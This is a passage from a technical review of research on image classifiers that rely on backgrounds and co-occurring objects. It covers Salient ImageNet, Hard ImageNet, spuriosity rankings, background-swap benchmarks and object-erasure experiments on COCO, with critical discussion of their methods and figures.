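x + σ(z ⊙ m),

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The noise is strongest where the map is close to 1, and the rest of the picture hardly changes. At σ = 0.25 a person can still see what the picture shows. Singla and Feizi gave the altered photographs to an ordinary ResNet-50 and measured how far its accuracy fell.

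Singla and Feizi give fingers as an example of a spurious feature for the class "band aid". The class has two spurious units, and adding noise to their regions of the images lowered accuracy by 41.54 and 43.08 percentage points. Each set has 65 photographs, so these drops mean 27 and 28 fewer correct answers. The class for plates also has two spurious units, with drops of 32.31 and 36.92 points. Singla and Feizi identify the second as food, and the same unit also detects food in photographs of ice cream.

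ResNet-152 may have done badly on ObjectNet's plates because most plates in its training images had food on them. The noise test shows that another network trained on ImageNet uses the food to recognize plates. The soup bowl class has three spurious units, and noise over each lowered accuracy by 34 to 49 points, which fits the finding that VGG-16 has trouble with empty bowls. In both classes, reliance on a co-occurring object overlaps with narrow training coverage, because training on few empty plates or bowls does little to teach a network to recognize them without food.

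Workers can call a feature spurious even if it makes little difference to the network. Pineapples and bullet trains each have a spurious unit, but adding noise to its region lowers accuracy by only about 1.5 points. Workers identify a possible companion to the object, and the noise test estimates how much the network depends on it.

### Is the noise test fair?

The map for a lake covers more of the picture than the map for a duck's head, so the same σ adds more noise in total. To check whether this affected the results, Singla and Feizi strengthened the noise on the smaller regions until the totals were similar. They report that the trends stayed much the same, and the results for drakes agree. With about equal noise, the largest fall in accuracy was 46 points for a spurious region and 17 for a part of the bird.

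The result reversed for some other birds. At the standard strength, noise on a core region of house finches lowered accuracy by 3 points, and noise on a spurious region lowered it by 25. When the total noise in the two regions was equal, noise on the core region lowered accuracy by 60 points. The classifier also depended more on the core region for coucals and jacamars after this adjustment. The standard test can therefore exaggerate reliance on large surroundings. The drops for band aids and plates show that the spurious regions matter, but not that they matter more than the object.

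In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) found further problems with the original comparison. The core and spurious maps often overlapped, and the two kinds of accuracy were measured on different photographs. The spurious maps were also less reliable. In a larger check, workers confirmed that the maps consistently highlighted the same feature for 96% of core units but only 87% of spurious ones.

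Their revised test uses the same photographs for both measurements. It enlarges the core region slightly and treats everything outside it as non-core. Core accuracy, A, is accuracy with noise outside the core region, and spurious accuracy, B, is accuracy with noise inside it. A network that relies on the object should have a high A and a low B. The difference between them is hard to compare across networks, because one that tolerates noise well will score highly on both. Singla and colleagues therefore divide the difference by the largest value it could have at that overall level of accuracy:

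relative core sensitivity = (A − B) / [2 × min(a, 1 − a)], where a = (A + B)/2.

The score is positive when the network depends more on the core region and negative when it depends more on the rest of the image. Singla and colleagues tested 42 models, including convolutional networks such as ResNet, which build up features from neighbouring pixels, and vision transformers, which compare patches from across the image. The convolutional networks averaged 0.41 and the transformers 0.23. CLIP's transformer versions scored lowest. Singla and colleagues suggest that transformers lack a built-in preference that helps convolutional networks focus on the object, but they did not test this.

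### Removing the object from 15 classes

Singla and colleagues also extended the human labels to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Workers judged 630 of the 5,000 pairs of class and unit to be spurious, and these pairs covered 357 classes. In 15 classes, all five units were spurious. None of the network's most important features for sunglasses was part of the sunglasses.

*Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) turned these 15 classes into a test. Twelve are things that people wear or use: sunglasses, swimming caps, snorkels, miniskirts, seat belts, skis, dog sleds, volleyballs, hockey pucks, balance beams, horizontal bars and the space bar of a keyboard. The others are baseball players, howler monkeys and patios. The test uses ImageNet's own photographs, 19,097 for training and 750 for validation, and adds an outline of the object in each. Five workers outlined the object in each validation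 photograph, and a pixel counted as part of the object if most of them had included it.

Moayeri and colleagues used the outlines to remove the object and check whether the classifier still gave its class. They first painted the object grey. Because its silhouette might still reveal the class, they also greyed out a whole box around it. Finally, they covered the box with a neighbouring piece of the same photograph. The table shows how often two networks still gave the original class. Each had learned to choose among the 15 classes through a new last layer. DeiT is a small vision transformer.

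| What the network saw | DeiT | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 96.79% | 94.25% |
| Object painted grey | 84.22% | 75.94% |
| Box around it painted grey | 80.48% | 69.39% |
| Box covered with a neighbouring patch | 81.15% | 67.38% |

Random guesses would give about 7%. The scores are still easier to reach than they look, because the balance beam and the horizontal bar are almost the only classes on the list likely to appear in a gymnasium. DeiT in its original form had a harder task, since it had to choose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. It still gave the missing object's class for more than half of the photographs, whichever way Moayeri and colleagues had removed the object. This was several times the rate for 20 more ordinary classes, such as common animals and vehicles.

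Painting the object grey is the weakest of these tests for sunglasses, since a grey shape over someone's eyes still looks a lot like sunglasses. Covering the glasses with the neighbouring patch is more convincing because it removes both the colour and the outline. But a correct answer after removal shows only that the surroundings are enough to produce it. In the earlier log-odds formula, a network can draw equally strong evidence for "sunglasses" from the context and from the glasses themselves, and it would then still recognise a pair on a table.

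To roughly compare how much the networks rely on the object and on its background, Moayeri and colleagues added equal amounts of noise to each, which avoids the problem with the house finches. In many cases, noise in the background lowered accuracy more. This suggests that for this group of classes, the networks depend on the surroundings and don't just use them as extra evidence.

The objects in these classes are also smaller and less centred than those in the ordinary classes. Test photographs are usually resized and cropped to the middle. This cropping never removed more than a quarter of an object in the ordinary classes, but it sometimes removed an object in Hard ImageNet completely. A network can classify such a photograph correctly only by using the object's companion. Training photographs are usually cropped at random, so some labelled "snorkel" probably contained a swimmer and no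 snorkel. The network could have reduced its error on those only by learning to recognise the swimmer.

Howler monkeys and baseball players are larger and nearer the centre, so size can't explain every class. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that dense foliage and the green and brown of a baseball field are very easy to detect.

All the removal tests visibly alter the photograph, which can leave a patch or silhouette that the classifier could use as a clue. Spurious ImageNet, the collection built for *Spurious Features Everywhere*, avoids this by using unretouched photographs, like the empty bird feeder described earlier. The equivalent for sunglasses would be a face without them, and for the balance beam, a group of children in a gymnasium with no beam. Like the removal tests, these photographs can't show whether the network would fail to recognize the sunglasses on the table.

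### Sorting photographs by their companions

For that question, the useful photographs are the ones in ImageNet itself that happen to lack the companion. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, found them by sorting. They gave every photograph x in class c a score for how strongly it activates the spurious units of that class:

spuriosity(x, c) = average over the spurious units i of [rᵢ(x) − μᵢ] / sᵢ.

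Here rᵢ(x) is the activation of unit i, and μᵢ and sᵢ are its mean and standard deviation over the photographs of the class. Dividing by the standard deviation stops one very active unit from dominating the average. Otters in rippling water rank highest in their class, and otters on land rank lowest.

The spurious gap is accuracy on the ten highest-ranked validation photographs minus accuracy on the ten lowest-ranked. Moayeri and colleagues computed it for the 357 classes with at least one spurious unit. All 89 models they tested did worse on the lowest-ranked photographs, by about 10 to 30 percentage points on average. The models date from 2022 or earlier, so the gap may be different for newer ones. The result comes from unaltered photographs and is the most direct evidence so far that classifiers have trouble with objects shown without the things that usually appear with them.

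Hard ImageNet has similar rankings for its own classes, which give a better idea of what the photographs look like. Photographs of skis rank high when they show snow and someone skiing, and photographs of snorkels rank high when they show people and water. A standard ResNet-50 was much less accurate on low-ranked photographs of both classes.

### Training data and training method

Moayeri and colleagues found that the gap's variance across classes was 3.1 times its variance across models. The models also tended to have large gaps in the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. The researchers concluded that training data matters far more than training method, since networks of very different designs had learned the same patterns from the same photographs.

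This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Apart from the CLIP models, all 89 had been trained on ImageNet, so the comparison covered a wide range of methods with almost no variation in training data. A direct test would train the same network on two collections, one with many more images of unworn sunglasses and empty plates than the other, and compare the gaps.

The small number of photographs per class also affects both figures. Each class gap depends on 20 photographs, so one unusually hard photograph can move it by up to 10 points for every model at once. This increases the variance between classes and makes the models look more alike. It hardly affects the variance between models, because each model's average covers several thousand photographs.

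CLIP trained on different data, so it could have been an informative exception, but the results for it conflict. *Spuriosity Rankings* lists the CLIP models as the most biased in its introduction, but its results section reports that they did better on photographs without the companion than their accuracy on the other photographs would predict. In the noise test by Singla and colleagues, CLIP's transformers relied least on the object. That test measures something different, since a model may lose a lot of accuracy when there is noise in the background and still cope well with a clean photograph of an otter on land. Clean photographs are the better guide to how a model handles untypical presentations.

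### When the companion has a class of its own

In 15.7% of the classes, the models did worse when the companion was present. For car wheels, an extreme case, average accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the photographs in which the body of the car was most prominent. The network has learned to associate car bodies with car wheels, but also with several classes of car, and the evidence for those classes is stronger. Moayeri and colleagues call this a collision between spurious features. Such collisions can happen often, because 63.8% of the spurious features they found were core features of some other class.

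ImageNet has no class for faces, so a face can raise the score for "sunglasses" without raising the score for a competing class. Shoes do have their own classes. If a classifier has learned that socks often appear with shoes, adding a shoe to the image raises its score for "sock" but usually raises its score for the shoe by more. Relying on co-occurring objects can therefore cause a classifier to miss sunglasses when there is no face in the image and to miss a sock when there is a shoe.

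Labels are part of the problem too. Many of the photographs behind the negative gaps contain several objects, and the label names a less obvious one, such as a car wheel on a complete car, where "sports car" would be a reasonable answer. Moayeri and colleagues suggest using negative gaps to find doubtful labels, and cropping to the region that activates the core units so that the labelled object becomes the main subject. As with Borji's boxes, a correct answer after cropping would not show whether the companion or the label had caused the error.

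### Disputed labels and harder photographs

Fingers seem clearly spurious for a sticking plaster, but other cases are less clear. Workers were given examples in the questionnaire that settled in advance how to treat wearers and users: a baby is not part of a bassinet, and legs are not part of a maillot, a close-fitting garment for dancers. Someone who thinks of a patio as an outdoor room with chairs in it might count the furniture as part of the object, and under that definition it isn't an error for a network to rely on the chairs. Having five people vote doesn't resolve such a disagreement about what the class means.

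The same feature can also be core in one class and spurious in another. Flowers are core for daisies but spurious for monarch butterflies, and mountains are core for volcanoes but spurious for skis. The method allows for this by labelling each class-unit pair separately.

A more serious difficulty is that the surroundings can be the best evidence available, as with the covered sock. Singla and colleagues give the example of a lit match, where the flame isn't part of the matchstick but its glare can hide the stick almost completely. A network that ignored the flame would have little left to recognise.

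The rankings also may not isolate the effect of the missing companion, because low-ranked photographs could be unusual in other ways. Highly ranked howler monkeys are all seen from below against trees and sky, so the low-ranked ones differ in viewpoint as well as background. Sunglasses without a face may be folded, lie among other objects, or take up less of the picture. Any of these differences could lower accuracy for all 89 models, which would also make the gaps consistent across models.

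The choice of units adds to this problem. The units were among the five that contributed most to the class score in the network used for the ranking, so a photograph that activates them weakly is likely to have a low class score in that network, whatever the units detect. Sorting by core units would probably produce a gap too. The spurious gap is strong evidence of reliance on the object's companions only where it is large compared with the gap from core units, or where photographs at both ends of the ranking show the object equally well.

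### Training networks to rely less on companions

Core Risk Minimization tries to reduce the reliance during training. Ordinary training adjusts the network to lower its average error on the photographs. In this variant, the network instead sees

x + z ⊙ (1 − c),

where c is the map of the core region and z is random noise. The object stays clear and everything else becomes noisy, so the network can lower its error most reliably by using the object. When no core region is known, c is set to 1 everywhere and training proceeds as usual. This leaves the network free to use the flame when it can't see the match.

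Singla and colleagues added the noise to only about half of the batches of training images, because networks trained with it on every batch did worse on clean photographs. They also penalized networks whose error changed too easily with small changes outside the core region. Core accuracy of a ResNet-50 rose from 52.0% to 63.9%, while accuracy on clean photographs went from 74.4% to 75.0%, a change no larger than the variation between training runs. The test used the same kind of noise as the training, so some of the gain in core accuracy may come from training on that noise.

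In a different test, using Hard ImageNet, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi applied the method to the last layer of the ResNet-50 in the table above. The model still gave the hidden object's class for 68.3% of photographs in which a neighbouring patch covered the object, compared with 67.4% before. Adding a second method, which retrained the layer on equal numbers of photographs with strong and weak companions, lowered the figure to 63.9%. Accuracy on the original photographs fell from 94.3% to 92.9% with the first method alone, and to 91.3% with both.

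Retraining was more successful across the wider set of 357 classes. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues retrained the last layers of five networks on the 100 lowest-ranked training photographs from each class. The gap between the two ends of the ranking shrank by 10 to 20 points, while overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random photographs per class did not have this effect on the gap. Since overall accuracy fell, the gap may have shrunk partly because the networks did worse on photographs with the companion, as well as because they did better on those without it.

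On ObjectNet, retraining the last layer recovered only part of the lost accuracy, which suggested that the network's features were poor for objects in odd positions. Retraining had a larger effect here, which suggests that for many companion classes the network already has usable features for the object, but its last layer gives the companion too much weight. This explanation fits sunglasses and balance beams less well, because none of the five most important units for those classes detected the object. A new last layer may therefore have had few object features to use.

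## Objects placed on increasingly unlikely backgrounds

A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes a picture when something warm or moving passes it, so its background hardly changes between pictures. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used camera-trap images to test whether a network that recognises an animal in one place will recognise it in another. From 57,868 images taken at 20 locations in the American Southwest, they trained a network on images from ten locations, then tested it on images taken on other days at those ten and on images from nine new locations. The network misclassified 19.06% of the test images from familiar locations and 41.04% of those from new ones.

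Beery and colleagues also trained and tested a network on boxes cropped around the animals. Cropping more than halved the error rates, to 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones, but the rate at new locations was still more than twice as high. The strip of background left inside each box may be partly responsible. A new location can also bring a different camera, and some cameras lit the animals with infrared while others used a white flash. The experiment shows that the network depended on the place, but it doesn't establish that the scenery was the reason. *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024) still lists poor results at new locations among the obstacles to using such models.

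### Cut-outs and search results

A cleaner test keeps the object's pixels and replaces the background. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues did this with ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes such as dog, insect and vehicle. They cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from another photograph, either of the same class or of a random one. Both versions have rough edges and traces of the old background, so the difference in accuracy between them, which they call the background gap, measures the effect of the background's class. The gap was 6 to 14 percentage points for networks trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 for networks trained only on the nine broad classes.

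The same-class version was an essential control. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet correctly classified 96.2% of the original photographs, 82.3% of the objects on same-class backgrounds and 76.3% of those on random backgrounds. About 14 points of the 20-point drop occurred without a change in the background's class, so comparing random backgrounds with the original photographs would have more than tripled the apparent effect of changing the class. This also weakens the study's estimate that classifiers need the background for about 35% of images. The estimate counts images that the network classified correctly in their original form but got wrong when the object was on a random background, so it includes objects that the network missed only because of the pasting.

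Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on images with the objects removed. These networks reached roughly 40% to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing, so backgrounds carry information about the class. Networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs scored only 12% to 21% on the same kind of image. More accurate networks did better on backgrounds alone but also tended to have smaller background gaps, so their improved use of backgrounds didn't make them easier to mislead.

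The most quoted result is that, for 87.5% of the objects, some background makes the network answer with the background's class. That figure comes from searching for the worst background for each object, so the background gap is a better guide to what happens on an average background.

Pasting objects onto new backgrounds may exaggerate the problem. *FOCUS* (Kattakinda and Feizi, 2022) instead used real photographs, found by searching the web for phrases such as "bird indoors". Workers checked the results and recorded the location, weather and time of day, leaving about 21,000 photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. When at least one of these conditions was uncommon for the object, accuracy was 29.8 points lower for ResNet-50 and 21.6 points lower for CLIP. Across eight models, the gap was 15 to 20 points for an uncommon location, 17 to 23 for uncommon weather, and 0 to 12 for night.

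These gaps are larger than those in ImageNet-9, but the two groups of photographs differ in more than background. Fog and falling snow hide the object as well as change the scene. The planes on water include seaplanes, whereas ImageNet's two classes of plane are airliners and warplanes, so this narrow coverage could explain some of those errors. The scoring also affects the results, because Kattakinda and Feizi counted any answer outside the ten kinds of object as wrong, including "seashore" for a picture taken at sea.

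A similar collection, CounterAnimal, has real photographs of 45 kinds of animals in usual and unusual surroundings, such as polar bears on grass. *SwordBench* (2026) describes a significant drop in CLIP models' performance on the photographs with unusual surroundings.

### How ImageNet-OOC1k grades a background

All of these tests divide backgrounds into usual and unusual ones. Bersch, Tran and Roig built ImageNet-OOC1k, the test set in *How Far Is Too Far?*, to measure what happens in between. They started from ImageNet photographs with an exact outline of the object. A person selected the area to remove, and an image-generating network filled the hole. They repeated the filling where necessary and kept only the 1,137 backgrounds that looked right on inspection. They also used the outlines to cut out 12,321 objects from 918 classes.

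For the main test, the researchers chose 260 backgrounds, ten from each of 26 groups such as sea, forest, table and hall. They pasted up to four objects from each class onto every background, at random positions and at no more than half the background's width and height. This produced 953,862 composite pictures.

Xiao and colleagues had avoided filling holes with a trained network. Such a network may have learned that insects sit on flowers, and could paint an insect into the hole. A person checking the images can catch an obvious insect, but not fainter traces that only a classifier would detect. The filling also leaves the rest of the scene unchanged, including any people, so "background" here includes co-occurring objects as well as the setting. UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures of cars, varies the setting and these objects separately.

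To grade the backgrounds, Bersch and colleagues gave each one the class of the object they had removed. If they removed a hen from a farmyard, the farmyard counts as a "hen" background, and its distance from a pasted television is the distance between the classes "hen" and "television". They took that distance from the last layer of trained classifiers, which holds one list of weights for each class. Two classes with similar weights respond to similar features. If uᵢ and uⱼ are the weights for classes i and j, their distance in one network is

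D(i, j) = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖),

which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Bersch and colleagues computed this for ten networks, five vision transformers and five convolutional networks. They put the ten sets of distances on a common scale, averaged them, and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. For each background, they could then rank all the classes from nearest to farthest.

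This measures the distance between two objects, not between an object and a scene. A living room with its television removed is an ordinary place for a cat, but its distance from "cat" depends only on how the classifiers treat cats and televisions.

### What 35 models did

Bersch and colleagues tested 35 models, all from 2023 or earlier, including ResNets, vision transformers and one version of CLIP. When they placed the cut-out objects on a black, white or random-noise background, accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 points compared with the original photographs, with little difference between the three. The models still recognised most of the objects without any scenery.

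Six representative models still named the object's class in 13.3% of pictures on average after the object was removed and the hole filled. This is much further above chance than the 12% to 21% in ImageNet-9, because these models were choosing among 1,000 classes and guesses would be right 0.1% of the time. For the best of the 35 models, the missing object's class was among the top five answers for about 40% of the backgrounds. About a quarter of the wrong answers were still among the 25 classes nearest to the missing object's, compared with 2.9% when Bersch and colleagues shuffled the labels.

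The main result is that every model was less accurate when the pasted object's class was far from the background's. Between the 25 nearest classes and the 25 farthest, accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points depending on the model, and by 14.5 points on average. In a fit to individual pictures, the odds of a correct answer fell by nearly 4% for every 100 places in the ranking, or by roughly a third over the whole range. A straight line fitted to the same results drops by only about 9 points from end to end for the median model, so accuracy must fall faster towards one or both ends of the ranking than in the middle.

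We would expect a gradual decline from the log-odds formula at the start of the report. A background that suggests "hen" also raises the scores of other classes with similar weights, so a farmyard raises the score for a pasted duck somewhat and the score for a television little or not at all. This isn't a full explanation, because the farmyard raises the scores of rival birds as much as the duck's, but it shows how accuracy could fall gradually rather than suddenly in a network that just adds up evidence.

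CLIP followed the same trend, so training on text did not remove the effect. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) found a bias towards the background in diffusion classifiers, a very different kind of model. A diffusion classifier uses an image generator and picks the class that lets the generator reconstruct the picture with the least error. Most of that error came from the background, even in unaltered pictures, so the background strongly affects which class the model picks.

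### Scenes where distance seems to help

Accuracy declines with distance on average, but it rises on some backgrounds. Bersch and colleagues used five of the models to compute a rank correlation between distance and accuracy for each of the 260 backgrounds. The correlation was negative for 184 backgrounds and positive for 76. It was above 0.5 for 25 of them, while chance would produce only about three such cases if distance had no effect on any background. Most of the backgrounds with a strong decline were natural scenes such as forests and seas, while rooms, streets and other human-made scenes more often showed a rise.

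Bersch and colleagues hypothesize that natural scenes create stronger expectations because few things belong in the open sea, while almost anything can stand on a table.

The correlations between accuracy and distance for single backgrounds may arise because some objects are easier to recognise than others, whatever the background. The classes nearest to a forest background are mostly animals, since the object removed to make the background was usually an animal, and the farthest are mostly manufactured things. For a kitchen table, the order is probably reversed. If cut-out animals are easier to recognise than cut-out household objects on any background, accuracy will fall with distance from the forest and rise with distance from the table, even if neither background affects the network. The correlations use raw accuracy, so they don't rule this out. Subtracting each object's accuracy on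 plain black before computing them would be a simple check.

### Errors in which the object is found but lost

A network may misclassify an image because it never detected the object, or because it detected the object but still gave a different answer. Bersch and colleagues looked inside ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, to distinguish these cases. ViT-B/16 divides an image into 196 patches in a 14-by-14 grid. It keeps a list of numbers for each patch, plus one extra list, the class token, which belongs to no patch. Information passes between the lists over twelve layers, and the network computes its final answer from the class token alone.

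In a technique called the logit lens, the last layer is applied to a single patch, as if that patch were the class token, to see which class scores highest for it. Bersch and colleagues used this technique on 75,000 of the composites and called an error "found but lost" if the correct class scored highest for at least 20 patches. These errors made up 14.1% of all the pictures. Since the network classified 57.2% correctly, they were about a third of its mistakes. The correct class was usually a close second, and it was among the top five in 98.7% of cases.

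In these errors, about 54 patches favoured the right class by the end, compared with 142 in the clearest successes and three or four when the network had not detected the object. The pasted object covers about a tenth of the picture on average, or roughly 20 patches. Many of the 54 must therefore lie on the background, and they favour the object only because information has passed between patches, so a patch's answer also depends on what is visible elsewhere in the picture.

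In the last layer, the patches moved further towards the right class while the class token moved away from it. The class token's closeness to the right class, on a scale from 0 to 100%, dropped from about 48% to 23%. Part of this drop comes from how the cases were selected, so not all of it is evidence that the network discards a correct answer in the last layer. Every found-but-lost case has a wrong final answer by definition, so closeness must fall on any picture where the class token was right one layer earlier.

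These errors also explain little of the main result. As distance increased, the network failed to detect the object in most of the extra mistakes, and the share of errors in which it found the object but then lost it changed only modestly.

### The re-ranking test

If the right class is in second place, a rule that knows when to swap the top two answers could recover it. Bersch and colleagues swapped them when three conditions held:

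- The scores of the two classes were close.
- The patches favouring the runner-up formed a tighter cluster, one layer before the end, than those favouring the winner.
- The two classes were far apart on the distance scale, which prevents swaps between, say, two similar birds.

The rule corrected 4,277 found-but-lost errors and 428 others, but it spoiled 456 correct answers. Accuracy rose by 5.7 points, and the rule corrected 9.4 found-but-lost errors for each correct answer it spoiled. Bersch and colleagues had chosen the thresholds using the same 75,000 pictures, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones. They then applied the rule with the same thresholds to four other networks.

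| Network | Accuracy before | Found-but-lost share | Gain in accuracy | Recovered per correct answer broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 57.2% | 14.1% | 5.7 points | 9.4 |
| ViT-S/16 | 46.3% | 5.7% | 0.9 points | 0.7 |
| ViT-L/16 | 58.7% | 8.2% | 1.1 points | 2.3 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 52.5% | 8.3% | 1.9 points | 2.2 |
| ViT-RelPos-B/16 | 51.9% | 14.9% | 1.9 points | 1.9 |

The gains of 0.9 to 1.9 points are a better guide to how well the rule works without tuning. On ViT-S/16, the rule introduced more new errors than it fixed found-but-lost errors, and accuracy rose only because it also happened to correct other mistakes.

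Bersch and colleagues suggest that the network fails to combine evidence it already has, but they don't claim that the test proves this. The rule changes the answer after the network has finished, and the experiment doesn't alter how the class token collects information. A causal test would have to alter that process, for example by making the class token draw more on the patches that favour the object, and then check whether the errors disappear.

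The rule may also work because of how the pictures were made, rather than because of anything in the network. In each picture, the correct answer is a compact object pasted onto a wide scene, so preferring compact clusters favors the correct answer. In an ordinary photograph labelled "seashore", the same preference could lead to the wrong answer.

ViT-RelPos-B/16 has no class token and averages its patches instead. It still has the largest share of found-but-lost errors, but for this model the term means only that the patches favouring the object were outweighed by the rest. In these errors the background provided more evidence than the object, which needn't involve a special fault in the final step.

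### Could the pasting cause the decline?

Composites have hard edges, odd lighting and objects of the wrong size. These flaws lower accuracy in general, but they can explain why accuracy falls as distance increases only if they also get worse with distance. Bersch and colleagues checked 18 properties of the composites, including the object's size, its position and the complexity of its outline. None had a correlation with distance stronger than 0.027, positive or negative.

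They then re-estimated the decline, allowing for the object's position and size and for differences in difficulty among backgrounds and among cut-outs. The average fall shrank from 14.5 points to 9.9, but accuracy still declined in all 35 models. Most of the reduction came from allowing for the difficulty of the cut-outs, so the objects on less likely backgrounds were, on average, somewhat harder to recognise on any background. On a separate sample of 30,000 composites, allowing for jumps in brightness and colour at the object's edge made almost no difference.

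Bersch and colleagues acknowledge that these controls do not rule out visual clashes between a particular object and scene, for instance in lighting or perspective. Such clashes may be more common between distant classes.

The controls also apply only to the decline. The loss of 12 to 16 points on plain backgrounds is the difference between cut-outs and untouched photographs, the same kind of comparison that would have misled Xiao and colleagues. Some of the loss may therefore come from the cutting instead of the missing scenery.

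Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, used a more direct check for artefacts. He pasted each object back onto its own background and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers out of 800 changed by more than eight. The test used eight kinds of animal and vehicle and eight backgrounds, such as sea, grass and clouds. Li used twenty classifiers to find the hardest way to match each object with a different background, then tried that matching on other classifiers with new photographs. The 14 that passed the check averaged 50.3% accuracy on random matchings and 43.7% on the hardest one.

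Accuracy fell by 6.6 points in classifiers that handle pasted objects well, which is good evidence that the background itself matters, but the effect varies by class. Compared with plain grey, no background changed accuracy on dogs by more than about 2 points, while accuracy on airplanes fell by 4 points on clouds and 51 on buildings. When Li left out airplanes, trucks and their two hardest backgrounds, accuracy on the remaining objects fell by only about 3 points.

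### Measuring distance with classifiers

Bersch and colleagues used classifiers to define the distances that they then used to explain classifiers' mistakes, which could be circular. Eight of the ten networks behind the distances were also among the 35 they tested. If this overlap caused the result, those eight should have declined most. They fell by 15.4 points on average, compared with 17.2 for six related models that had not contributed and 13.3 for 21 models from other families. The contributors also generally did not decline more under distances measured with their own weights than under those measured with another model's. ResNet-101 was an exception, but its weights also produced an unusually steep decline in the other models.

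Bersch and colleagues also replaced the distances entirely, using DINOv1, DINOv2 and MAE, networks that learn from images without labels. They trained a new last layer on each network to recognise ImageNet's classes, then computed distances from that layer's weights. As an alternative to using the weights, they used DINOv2 to measure how similar the example photographs of two classes are.

| Source of the distances | Change in accuracy from nearest to farthest |
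|---|---|
| Ten ImageNet classifiers | −14.5 points |
| New last layer on DINOv1 | −8.1 points |
| New last layer on DINOv2 | −10.2 points |
| New last layer on MAE | −12.5 points |
| Similarity of example photographs, DINOv2 | +2.2 points |

The decline isn't specific to the original ten networks, but it depends on how distance is measured. Accuracy fell and then rose when distance was based on photograph similarity or on WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. Distances based on CLIP's text component gave the same pattern in most models, though CLIP's own accuracy kept declining overall.

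Bersch and colleagues argue that a classifier's weights are the right measure of similarity between classes because they capture what separates one class from another, which is what a network must decide when object and background suggest different classes. This defence is fair, but it narrows the claim to one about similarity measured by an ImageNet classifier: accuracy falls as the class the background was taken from becomes less similar to the object's class. Nobody has tested whether people would rank the same backgrounds as increasingly unlikely.

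In Li's tests, how often an object and a background appear together was a poor guide to how much the background harmed recognition. Airplanes were hardest to recognize against buildings, although 37% of COCO's airplane photographs also show a building. Trucks were hardest to recognize against the sea, which appears in 2% of truck photographs. But Li's building backgrounds fill at least 90% of the frame with a building, and an airplane in front of a wall of windows is much rarer than one with a terminal in the distance.

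## Objects without their usual companions

A new background often brings new objects with it, so testing the effect of an object's companions means changing particular objects and leaving the rest of the scene alone. In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) erased objects from COCO photographs one at a time. They cut out each object along the outline supplied with the dataset, and a second network filled the hole with plausible surroundings. Large holes are hard to fill, so they erased only objects covering less than 30% of the picture.

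Their classifier, based on VGG-19, scores each of COCO's 80 classes separately, so it can detect both a mouse and a monitor in the same photograph. An ImageNet classifier has to label a photograph of a sock and a shoe as one or the other.

### Erasing the mouse or the monitor

If a classifier recognises the mouse itself, erasing the mouse should lower the "mouse" score at least as much as erasing anything else. Shetty and colleagues expressed this as

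S(I − d) ≥ S(I − c) for every companion d,

where S is the score for the target class c, I − c is the photograph without the target object, and I − d is the photograph without one companion. The classifier broke this rule in 34% of cases. The figure was about 95% for mice, 58% for keyboards, and over half for sinks and tennis rackets. It was much lower for visually distinctive animals such as zebras and giraffes.

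The classifier had nevertheless reached an average precision of 0.88 out of 1 on computer mice. Average precision, the usual measure, is high when a classifier scores photographs that contain the object above those that don't. Mice and monitors appear together so often in COCO that a network can rank ordinary photographs well by detecting monitors.

In the pictured examples with skateboards and frisbees, the object's score was higher when only the person remained than when only the object did. In a photograph of a desk, the "keyboard" score was 4.67 without the keyboard and 1.99 without the monitors. If these are raw scores, as their size suggests, they correspond to probabilities of about 99% and 88%. The classifier would then have recognised the keyboard without the monitors, but wrongly reported a keyboard after it was removed. As with the removal tests on Hard ImageNet, a higher score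 without the object than without its companions doesn't show that the classifier misses the object when it appears without them.

The 34% figure also comes from a somewhat strict test, because one influential companion is enough to break the rule. When Shetty and colleagues averaged the scores over all the companions in a photograph, the figure fell to 24%. Erasing a monitor also changes far more of the picture than erasing a mouse. To check whether the editing itself did damage, the researchers erased a patch of the same shape elsewhere in the picture. This had almost no effect, but they showed it only for a few pictures and for a different kind of network, one that labels every pixel.

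Companions can also make recognition worse. Erasing an armchair improved that second network's labelling of chairs and sofas, probably because the armchair had made them ambiguous.

To make classifiers rely less on companion objects, Shetty and colleagues added photographs with objects erased to the training set. Average precision rose from 0.62 to 0.65 on unedited photographs of single objects, and from 0.50 to 0.54 on a collection of unusual scenes. A version that also penalised rule violations lowered their share from 95% to under 36% for mice and from 58% to 28% for keyboards.

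### Skis with and without skiers

COCO has few photographs of skis without a person for a classifier to learn from. *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021), which repeated an earlier study, counted 2,180 training photographs of skis with a person and 29 without.

The earlier study, *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2020), covered the 20 classes most closely tied to a companion. In one experiment, a classifier trained without any photographs of an object and its companion together scored almost the same on objects without their companions (28.4%) as on objects with them (28.7%). But a classifier that gave more weight to the rare photographs of objects without their companions did better on both, scoring 30.4% and 60.8%. As with the retraining on low-ranked photographs, a smaller gap may only reflect worse results on objects with their companions.

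### Scoring how unusual a pair is

Gairola and colleagues carried out a much broader test on newer models. They needed a measure of how unusual a pair of objects is, and simply counting shared photographs would not do, because people appear with almost everything and toasters with almost nothing. They used normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI, which compares how often two classes share a photograph with how often they would do so by chance:

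NPMI(a, b) = log[p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b))] / (−log p(a,b)).

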